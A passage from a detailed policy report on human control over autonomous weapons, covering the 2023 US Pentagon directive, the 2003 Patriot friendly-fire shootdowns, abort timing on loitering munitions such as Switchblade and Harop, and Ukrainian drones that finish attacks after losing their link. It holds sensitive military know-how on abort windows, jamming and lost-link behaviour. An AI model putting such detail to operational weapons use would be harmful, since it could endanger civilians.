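The matching clause of 2023 instead exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to function autonomously. A drone that begins seeking targets by itself once the enemy jams its link has such a mode, so it would normally have to pass senior review.

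The two versions differ little in practice, because the 2012 rule also allowed exceptions. A weapon that broke the rule no longer qualified for the exempt category, but senior officials could still approve it. Under both versions, a drone may select new targets after losing its link if the required officials have approved this beforehand. The 2012 text mentioned the danger explicitly, which made it harder for a design team to overlook.

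### No human in the loop

Officials often describe American policy as keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, has objected in War on the Rocks that no such requirement exists. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the think tank CSIS before the revision, also says that the phrase never appeared in the department's policy.

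The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by choosing the target type, area and time, then activating a weapon that nobody can call back. The 2023 text drops "human" before "operator" in several places, but the edit changes little because the text defines an operator as a person.

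In 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", as quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Even if that accurately describes current practice, the department could change the practice without amending the directive.

The same report described a targeting manual that the military revised in April 2026 and has not released. The manual predicts a shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor. It also suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. A shift from approving attacks to monitoring them would make operator abort far more important, because stopping an attack would become the person's main remaining task.

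### The policy debate of 2026

While the update was due, the Pentagon was reorganising itself around autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and an Army memo the next day called for several kinds of autonomous system, including artillery and combat vehicles, to reach units by fiscal year 2028 (Military Times, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, 2026). By early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the new command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but the panel's approval alone does not make them law.

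Part of the debate is about definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls for an update instead. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande go further, arguing that the directive should treat targeting software as an autonomous weapon in its own right if it can select targets and direct an attack without an operator. This matters for stopping attacks. If one program commands a hundred drones, recalling a drone sent to the wrong building may achieve little, because the program can send another. The operator would need to be able to cancel the target in the program or deactivate the program itself.

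The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has some evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its own guidance. It surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, and three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ability to deactivate a misbehaving system is of little use if nobody is monitoring it. However, the sample is tiny, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons.

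There is also little outside pressure. Nguyen and Horowitz, fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, assessed the June memorandum, which leaves accountability for military AI with the chain of command rather than external regulators.

### Control by advance instruction

The directive emphasizes design, review and the commander's intentions, which fits a broader view that people should exercise control mainly before a weapon is activated. The Army War College Press monograph and Robert Work's paper for CNAS both lean toward this view.

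In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the Australian researcher Kate Devitt proposes a more formal version of this idea, "advance control directives", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. A commander would deliberate beforehand and authorise what the weapon may do in later circumstances. The directives are meant for operations that run too fast for a person to follow, or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive throughout.

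Planning before launch has several advantages. A commander can consult a lawyer, study the map and ask who lives nearby, while a supervisor may have only a blurred picture and five seconds to decide. Instructions stored in the weapon also still work when communications are jammed, and they require fewer people. Bondar and Mande report that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission uses three to six people to operate a single first-person-view drone, which an army cannot sustain if it wants to fly thousands at once.

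The medical comparison also exposes a weakness. A doctor at the bedside can read the patient's instructions and ask whether they fit what has happened, but a weapon without a link to its operator has no one to make that check. It applies its instructions to whatever its sensors can detect.

The opposing view is that a person must still be able to intervene after the weapon is activated, and must have enough time to do so. ARI's proposal for a minimum decision time and the ICRC's call for timely intervention and deactivation both rest on this view. This approach is weak because it relies on communication links, attention and staff, all of which may be scarce in a large war.

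### A ceasefire after launch

A hypothetical case tests both views. At 13:00 a commander launches a drone to hunt rocket launchers until 15:00 in an area 10 kilometres square. At 13:40 the two governments announce a ceasefire that begins at 14:00. At 14:10 the drone finds a launcher.

The drone has correctly identified the launcher, with a confidence score of 0.98. It is inside the area and has 50 minutes left. Because it can keep to all its limits, the rule on ending engagements does not stop it, and neither would a doubt threshold. The strike could restart the war even though the software is working as its designers intended.

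If the link works, an operator who hears about the ceasefire 20 minutes before it takes effect can recall the drone in time, even if nobody foresaw a ceasefire when writing the drone's instructions. A minimum decision time adds little here, because the operator already has plenty of time and needs only to learn of the ceasefire and be able to reach the drone by radio. If the enemy is jamming the link, however, the operator may know about the ceasefire but be unable to recall the drone.

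Advance instructions can handle the ceasefire only if the commander allowed for something like it. The commander could make permission to attack expire every 15 minutes unless the operator renews it. The drone would then stop attacking soon after losing contact, but the enemy could disable every such drone by jamming it for 15 minutes. Alternatively, the commander could replace the two-hour flight with four 30-minute flights. The second would end at 14:00, and the commander would not launch the third. This requires no link to the drone, but it requires more launches and leaves less time to find each launcher.

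Advance instructions work better when the change is predictable and the weapon's sensors can detect it, as when a launcher drives out of the permitted area. They work badly when the change is news that the sensors can't pick up. It is therefore sensible to give a drone that flies for hours a communications link for unexpected changes, and permissions that expire quickly in case the link fails. A missile that arrives within a minute has to depend mostly on the commander's choices before launch.

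The 2023 directive does not clearly require either safeguard for the ceasefire drone. If senior officials had approved the drone for such missions, the commander could probably send it out for the full two hours without a link. The main obstacle would be the principle that the department must be able to disengage AI systems that show unintended behaviour. But attacking a real launcher, on time and in the right place, may not count as unintended behaviour.

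## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: human supervision at high speed

The American directive applies its lightest procedure to defensive weapons that fire on their own under human supervision. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) reports that at least 30 countries have such weapons. One of these weapons, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. In both cases, operators at the controls had the power to stop the attack.

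A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and launchers that fire interceptor missiles. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and similar systems, describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the battery is an operator-supervised weapon, because it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

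Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a missile shield of the early 1970s meant to fight a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are harder to tell apart. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in that war, though there were anecdotal reports of near misses, and Hawley thinks the experience led the Army to trust the automatic mode too much.

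In 2003 the Army again used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. But crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Whether a crew could fire at an object therefore depended largely on how the software labeled it.

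### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait with a pilot and a navigator aboard. It had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry's findings, reports that the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their radar screen, indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them.

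The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but received no answer. The crew launched an interceptor, which killed both airmen.

Two IFF codes could have identified the Tornado. The battery's equipment for the encrypted code was working, but the aircraft's was not, probably because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's system.

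The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the software classifying the Tornado as a missile and the aircraft's destruction, but that includes the interceptor's flight. The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Holding fire a little longer might therefore have saved the aircraft, even without proof that it was friendly.

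Accounts differ on how much of the attack was automatic. The British board wrote that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person made the decision. Hawley blames reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns, and writes that the Army let its batteries "remain" in that mode after the first. Some of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous". The board used it to mean that the battery was operating without its normal link to battalion headquarters, whereas FlightGlobal reported that the battery's "autonomous mode" had led to the wrong classification.

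The inquiries also placed the blame differently. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules for self-defence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US Defense Department news story. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and the way the Army used it.

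One of those factors was the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile. Its designers based the criteria on the many types in use around the world, so the criteria were very broad, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Because the Tornado matched the criteria well, an automatic stop for doubtful targets might not have saved the two airmen.

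### The F/A-18, 2 April

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. Other pilots were wary of Patriots too. UPI (2003) reported that the Navy pilot Nathan White, in his last email home, named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns.

By then commanders had added a safeguard. Batteries could stay in automatic mode, but their launchers would remain on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any launch.

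On 2 April, White and another pilot were flying back to their carrier after bombing targets in Baghdad. A US early-warning aircraft was tracking both jets and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but it listed them as unknown and did not connect its tracks with that report, according to CNA (2018), an American organisation that analyses military operations. CNA mentions no IFF exchange. The Patriot software then classified White's jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area the battery was defending.

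Hawley explains the error differently. He writes that electromagnetic interference created a false missile track. The interceptor flew towards the track, switched on its own seeker to look for a missile, and found White's jet instead. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, attributes such "ghost tracks" to Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft.

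Accounts of the order that preceded the launch differ more seriously. According to Hawley, the officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. CNA likewise describes an order to change the launch units' status, followed within a few seconds by an automatic launch. But according to Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In that version, officers decided to attack what they took for an Iraqi missile.

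The officer could have prevented the launch by leaving the launchers on standby. After his order, operators had only those few seconds to halt the engagement, and then the rest of the interceptor's flight to abort it. An Army board later decided there had been enough evidence to end the attack after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. Central Command found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley maintains that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

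If Hawley is right, the added safeguard made this accident possible. Keeping the launchers on standby blocked every launch but did not cancel the attack the software was preparing, so making a launcher ready had the same effect as ordering it to fire. The 2023 directive addresses this kind of mistake by requiring that an interface show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

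### Why nobody stopped the launches

Someone had to doubt the symbol on the screen to stop either launch, and the crews had little other information. The battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for communications equipment from the United States, and could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Defense Science Board found the same weakness across the force. Patriot, early-warning aircraft and naval air defences did not reliably share or match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".

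Some of the confirmation was also weaker than it looked. The software used the lack of an IFF reply as one of the characteristics of a hostile missile, so when the crew took the Tornado's lack of a reply as further evidence, they were partly counting the same fact twice. In the second case, two batteries reported a missile, and Central Command found that each report made everyone more confident in the other. But if the two radars were interfering with each other, a single fault could have produced both reports.

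An independent check takes time. Suppose the Patriot crew tracking the Tornado had radioed the neighbouring battery, which passed the question on to headquarters, and the answer came back the same way. If, as a hypothetical, each of the four messages took 15 seconds and looking up the track at headquarters took 20, the answer would have arrived after 80 seconds. The crew had only about 60 seconds, so they would have had to hold fire without the answer while believing that a missile was heading for them.

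In automatic mode, an operator who hesitates lets the attack proceed. Training can also make attacking the default when a person has to approve the launch. The British board reported that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew did launch the interceptor at the Tornado themselves, they took the same action the system would have taken in automatic mode.

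The Defense Science Board also criticised this reliance on the software. It found that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor fit for the war in Iraq. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. The 60 or so batteries in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

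Long quiet periods made it even harder for operators to doubt the system. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help in 2004 described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has only been monitoring also needs time to work out what is going on before intervening. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew becomes fully automatic in practice. Laboratory experiments have more directly tested this tendency to accept a machine's mistakes.

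Researchers disagree about how far better crews would have helped. Hawley criticises the Army for short courses built on rote drills, and for moving operators on before they became experts. The British board said the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but had practised recognising general threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. *Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced operators could have done much with so little time and information. It places more of the blame on how the Army and Raytheon, the main contractor, developed the software, with operators testing it only after major changes had become too expensive. It cites Paul Scharre's finding that operational tests had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the problem or covered it in operator training.

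The Tornado case supports both views. An expert might have known that the software often changed its classifications, and waited. But that expert would have depended much less on luck if the designers had tightened the criteria.

### Nine missiles and two aircraft

Patriot did well at its main task. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles harmed coalition forces. The missiles were slower and easier targets than the Scuds of 1991. A Central Command spokeswoman said that Patriot units had chosen not to fire at six more Iraqi missiles because of where they were likely to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Patriot units could therefore hold their fire at a real missile that threatened nothing, but they had far more trouble with an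 object that the software had misclassified.

Failing to fire can also kill people. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software prevented it from intercepting a Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Any rule that makes crews slower to fire has to take account of losses like that one as well as the two aircraft shot down in 2003.

The failure rate depends heavily on what one counts. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, but the third is the F-16's attack on a Patriot battery. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. Although all these figures cover the same month, Patriot looks fairly safe when judged per sortie but dangerous when judged per engagement.

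These figures do not show whether requiring a person to approve every launch would have worked better. According to the British account, a person did approve the first launch. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* took four minutes from first seeing an aircraft on radar to deciding to fire, and still shot down an Iranian airliner. The two Patriot shootdowns are strong evidence that a working stop control and a crew at the console do not guarantee that a mistaken attack will be stopped. The inquiries cannot show how often operators fail to stop one, because any mistaken attacks that Patriot crews cancelled in 2003 would have left no wreckage to investigate.

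### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each launch. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that needed intercepting, so the restriction's effect on missile defence remained unknown. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

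The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the encrypted IFF, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control over Patriot's main actions. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off. He also wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, which would have let the Tornado's crew follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

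The Army added oversight to the firing process and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors now teach operators how to question the software's classification, and Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army accepts the system can be wrong. But he reports that training did not get much longer, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software when events did not follow the script. He wants to keep automatic operation, because a mass missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot.

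Identifying friendly aircraft remains difficult with other systems too. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in an apparent friendly fire incident, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both crew members ejected safely.

### Control before the trigger pull

CNA uses White's death to argue that debates about autonomous weapons focus too much on the final decision to fire. It identifies several earlier points when people could have prevented the attack. Planners chose to put Patriot batteries near Karbala and did not set up return corridors to keep aircraft away from them. The crews of the early-warning aircraft and the batteries did not work towards a shared picture of the sky. Operators did not check their tracks against information from others, partly because their training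 had not emphasised it. They also did not consult higher headquarters, which might have known more.

Its wider evidence comes from attacks in which people made every decision. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties in the main fighting in Iraq in 2003. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers who expected an attack mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, killing one and wounding four.

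From 2009, commanders in Afghanistan relied more on planning to avoid civilian casualties. They studied normal civilian activity in an area before an operation, and positioned snipers in advance to reduce the need for artillery and bombs. CNA reports that civilian casualties fell with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. This is encouraging, but several policies changed at once and the weapons were not autonomous, so it does not show how much the same measures would reduce casualties from a weapon that picks its own targets.

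CNA concludes that states should aim to prevent mistaken attacks with whatever combination of planning, testing and supervision works, rather than focus on human control of the last step. Its criticism of relying on that step alone is convincing. A return corridor would have protected White without requiring anyone to be quick or sceptical, although planners will not prevent every error.

One of CNA's examples shows the value of being able to stop an attack after it has begun. In Uruzgan province in 2010, an American drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours and took the people in them for fighters. Image analysts had told the crew that there were children, but the ground forces who decided to attack never learned of it. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped firing only because they saw people running away in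 brightly coloured clothes of the kind Afghan women wear.

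## Loitering munitions and attack drones: aborting in flight and losing the link

The operator of a loitering munition usually has a camera picture of the target and some time to study it, both of which the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked. Many of these weapons also let the operator cancel an attack after the dive has begun. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 models that at least 16 states had acquired. Manufacturers advertise most of these weapons as requiring an operator to authorise each strike, watch the weapon through a two-way data link, and call off the strike if conditions change.

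Most loitering munitions do not clearly count as autonomous weapons, because a person authorises each strike. But their designers have put a lot of work into letting the operator abort, and the war in Ukraine has shown what happens to that ability when the link fails.

### How an operator calls off a strike

The Switchblade 300, made by the American company AeroVironment, weighs about 5.5 pounds and fits in a backpack. It can fly for about 15 minutes and carries a warhead comparable to a grenade. A soldier launches it from a tube, watches the video from its camera, and indicates what the camera should look at. The onboard computer then steers the weapon there.

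Shephard Media's *AeroVironment wins $4.9m US Army contract* says that once the operator has confirmed the target on the video, they send a command that arms the weapon and locks its trajectory onto the target. The attack then goes ahead unless the operator cancels it. In this respect, the rest of the dive is like an attack by an operator-supervised weapon, although here a person has chosen the target.

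AeroVironment calls the cancel command a "wave-off". C4ISRNET (2015) described it in an article that quotes William Nichols, who ran the US Army's programme for these weapons. The operator pulls back on a joystick, and the missile climbs out of its dive. The operator can then choose another target or detonate the warhead in the air. During flight, the operator can also change the height at which the warhead will explode, which may reduce harm to bystanders without cancelling the attack.

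Sources disagree on whether a Switchblade can be recovered after launch. Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* reports that an operator can call it off and then recover it. C4ISRNET and the reference page *AeroVironment Switchblade* both report that it cannot be recovered. The reference page adds that the operator can destroy the weapon in flight if its battery is running out and it has found no target. An aborted Switchblade still has to come down or blow up somewhere, and its warhead throws pellets mainly in the direction of flight, so the operator should consider where it is pointing as well as what is underneath it.

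### The last four seconds

According to Nichols, the wave-off works until about four seconds before detonation. AeroVironment said operators of the larger Switchblade 600 could abort "at any time" and then attack the same target or another one, as reported in ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020). The newer model may respond faster, but it must have some limit, because no aircraft can pull out of a dive instantly.

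The four seconds presumably cover the link delay and the climb, but not the time the operator needs to decide. The Switchblade 300 covers roughly 180 metres in four seconds at its top speed of about 100 miles per hour. If the operator also needs five seconds to decide, they must notice the problem while the munition is still about 400 metres from the target. Someone who runs out of a house at three metres per second can cover 12 metres in the last four seconds, and the operator might see this on the screen but be unable to abort the strike.

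Popular Science notes that the abort is useful only if the operator is "able and willing" to watch the video until it ends. A soldier under fire may prefer to take cover once the missile has locked on. The magazine compares firing a Switchblade, which has a short flight, to firing an anti-aircraft missile and trusting its guidance. The Switchblade still has an advantage over a large Reaper drone's missiles, because nobody can turn those around.

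### Harop and Tomahawk

The Harop, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is much larger. IAI's sales brochure, *HAROP* (2025), gives it an endurance of nine hours and lists tanks, command posts and air defences among its targets. IAI claims that the Harop can search a designated area without prior intelligence, identify targets and plan its own attack route, while a remote crew supervises and can abort. The brochure advertises both "autonomous platform operation" and "man-in-the-loop attack". This probably means that the Harop flies and searches by itself but a person approves the strike, though "supervised" could also describe a crew that only has a veto.

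After an abort, the Harop goes back to circling until the operator restarts the attack, according to ArmsNet, an online equipment database of unclear authorship. ArmsNet lists its top speed as 417 kilometres per hour. If it dived at that speed, an operator who needed the same eight seconds as in the earlier drone example would have to recognise a mistake while the Harop was still more than 900 metres from its target. IAI promised more for a smaller relative, the Mini Harpy, saying that operators could stop the attack "at any stage", according to the defence publisher Janes. As with the Switchblade 600, this can't be literally true in the last instant before impact.

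Endurance also affects how much an operator loses by aborting. A Harop crew that cancels an attack after one hour may have eight more hours to find a better moment, but a soldier who cancels a Switchblade attack in the fourteenth minute will probably lose the weapon without hitting anything. The soldier therefore has more reason to ignore a small doubt, even though the cancel command works in much the same way on both weapons.

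Both weapons differ from the older, radar-hunting Harpy, which many people describe as an autonomous weapon. Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether any army has used the Harpy in an autonomous mode.

The US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile can also change course after launch. Since the Block IV version entered service in 2004, controllers have been able to redirect it through a satellite link to another stored target or to new coordinates. At full range it flies for nearly two hours, and in that time a ceasefire may begin or a report may arrive that refugees have moved into the target building. Unlike a Switchblade operator, however, controllers do not normally watch the final approach on live video. They have to learn of a problem from another source, so redirection is much less useful when a bus arrives at the target 20 seconds before impact.

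### Evidence that operators abort strikes

Nichols made the most specific public claim that wave-offs save lives. The Army had bought Switchblades and sent them to Afghanistan in 2012, and Nichols, speaking for the Army, told C4ISRNET that the wave-off had prevented civilian casualties on "more than a dozen occasions". He gave no dates or places, and nobody appears to have verified the claim independently. Another Army official told Army Times, in remarks reprinted by Gizmodo, that soldiers had embraced the weapon and that almost no other weapon could be waved off a target after launch.

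Nichols was also comparing the Switchblade with mortars and other weapons that nobody can call back, so his claim doesn't show how reliably operators notice mistakes. His figure is consistent with operators cancelling 12 attacks that endangered civilians and missing one, which would make the abort an excellent safeguard, but also with their missing 100, which would make it a poor one.

No independently verified case of an aborted Harop or Switchblade strike appears to be public. There is better evidence of successful attacks. In May 2022, for example, the Ukrainian military released footage of a Switchblade attacking a Russian crew on top of their tank. Armies have more reason to publish their hits than attacks they nearly carried out on civilians.

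It should be possible to document an in-flight abort, because a loitering munition sends back video of what its operator saw before calling off the attack. An army could release that recording with the time and place. A cancelled Patriot launch leaves an outsider little to examine. Bode and Watts call on states to publish more about how people control these weapons and how operators train. They found that the lack of public data fundamentally limited what anyone could conclude about the quality of human control.

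The evidence so far shows that manufacturers sell a working abort function, and American officials say soldiers have used it, but it is not clear from this evidence how often operators use it when they should.

### Ukraine: finishing the attack without the operator

The United States sent hundreds of Switchblade 300s to Ukraine in 2022, but Ukrainian forces gradually used them less as Russian air defences and electronic warfare improved. Electronic warfare includes jamming, which drowns out radio signals with interference. Jamming can disrupt any satellite navigation, video feed to the operator or command link that a drone depends on. The operator always needs the command link to abort an attack, and usually needs the video too.

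Many Ukrainian drones now have a function that keeps them flying towards a marked target if jamming cuts the link during the final approach. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who works as an analyst for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, called it "target lock" in an interview with Business Insider, which El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* summarises. The operator marks a target on the video, and the drone's software then keeps following it. Zhluktenko said that operators often lose the signal shortly before impact, which makes the function useful.

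A drone can also lose its link without being jammed. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian report on the same interview, gives the example of the Hornet, a mid-range attack drone that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. Steep dives and sharp manoeuvres can break the connection, so the Hornet can lose its abort link because it has begun to attack.

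Companies also sell this ability as an add-on. The TFL-1 module, from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law, fits several types of drone and lets the operator select a target before the software takes over the tracking. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, the Norwegian journalist Valle (2026) describes the same division of work, in which people still fly the drones manually to the target area and neural networks recognise objects and steer the last part. He writes that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

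Zhluktenko places the gap in the last seconds of flight. The distance at which a link fails depends on the terrain, the drone's height, the equipment on both sides and, for the Hornet, the angle of the dive. As a rough guide, a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 28 metres each second, so it would be about 140 metres from its target if it lost its link five seconds before impact, and about 560 metres away if the link failed 20 seconds before.

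Whether the operator can still cancel depends on which part of the link has failed. If only the video has failed, the operator can still send an abort command without a live picture, which would be sensible if the last clear picture already showed something worrying. If the command link has failed, the operator can't stop the drone unless the connection comes back in time.

A link failure in the last few seconds before impact may make no difference to civilians. If a drone needs four seconds' notice to turn away, as the Switchblade did, an operator who loses the link three seconds before impact could no longer have aborted anyway. If the link fails 20 seconds before impact, the operator loses 16 seconds in which an abort would have worked. The danger of target lock therefore depends heavily on how early the link fails, and a rule that treated every lost connection alike would not account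 for this.

### Marked targets and searching drones

An operator may be unable to stop a drone with target lock, but that alone does not make the drone an autonomous weapon. If the operator marks a particular fuel truck and the drone follows it after losing its link, a person has still selected the target. But if the operator sends the drone to a road with instructions to find and attack a fuel truck, the software selects the target, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon whether or not its link works.

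Either drone could kill someone who walks up to the intended truck after the link fails. The searching drone could also attack the wrong truck.

Tracking software can blur this difference. Suppose the marked truck drives behind some trees and two similar trucks come out. The software has to identify which one the operator marked. Sari calls this problem individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one somebody checked. A system that can find its target again after losing sight of it is useful against moving vehicles, but its designers need to decide what level of confidence to require before it resumes the attack.

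Ukrainian experts appear to disagree about how much software has already taken over the choice of target. El HuffPost reports Zhluktenko's view that people remain significantly involved in every system now in use, especially in choosing the target. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, an expert says that AI helps select and recognise targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian drone units show publicly. Both could be right if the software suggests or recognises a vehicle that a person then approves. Anews notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in individual attacks.

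UNN's article also describes a drone that an operator guides to an area and that, after losing contact, searches for a target and identifies it independently. The article warns that on a 200-kilometre flight an error could make such a drone a danger to civilians or friendly troops. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does.

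In Operation Spider's Web, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled close to them in trucks, and claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. According to Ukraine's account, as Dnes.bg reports it, some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along planned routes, and detonated automatically when they detected their targets. People had chosen the bases and the routes. If they had also marked each aircraft, this was an advanced form of target lock. If a drone could detonate at any bomber it recognised, it was working as an autonomous weapon at that moment. The risk to civilians was probably low in either case, because few civilians are near the bombers on a military airfield.

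Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, writes that Russia's Lancet drone circles a set area and then attacks a preselected target without human intervention. But he adds in a footnote that nobody knows whether Russia has used it fully autonomously, because a person normally supervises it. "Preselected target" is also ambiguous, since it could mean one particular gun or any gun of a certain type.

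Russia has also made its long-range Geran drones less dependent on outside signals. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports a Ukrainian defence adviser's warning that the drones can now navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. This method replaces satellite navigation, which Ukraine can jam. It helps a drone reach a place someone has chosen, but does not by itself mean that the drone picks its own target. It also gives the operator no new way to call the drone back.

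### Four responses to a lost link

Designers have to decide before launch what a weapon will do if it loses the link to its operator. The table compares four common options. The ratings are reasoned judgments rather than test results, and assume the weapon otherwise works properly.

| Response | Risk to civilians | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | Low if the link fails seconds before impact, but rises with the time the weapon flies unsupervised | Lowest, because jamming does not save the target |
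| Circle without attacking | Low at first, but the weapon eventually runs out of power and may fall with its warhead | Lost time, and more exposure to air defences |
| Return | Low near the target, with some risk along the route and at the landing site | A lost strike, though the weapon may survive, and a risk that the enemy follows it to the launch site |
| Self-destruct | Low over an empty field, high over a street | A lost weapon and a lost strike, at little cost to the enemy |

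The risk of the first option depends heavily on how long the weapon flies unsupervised. If, for illustration, there is a 1% chance each minute that a civilian will enter the danger area, the chance is less than 0.1% over the last five seconds of a dive and about 26% over 30 minutes of flight.

Circling gives the operator a chance to reconnect, which helps if a hill or a sharp turn has blocked the signal, but helps less if a jammer stays on. A Harop could circle for hours, but a Switchblade would soon need another instruction. That instruction can't be to return, because nobody can recover a Switchblade.

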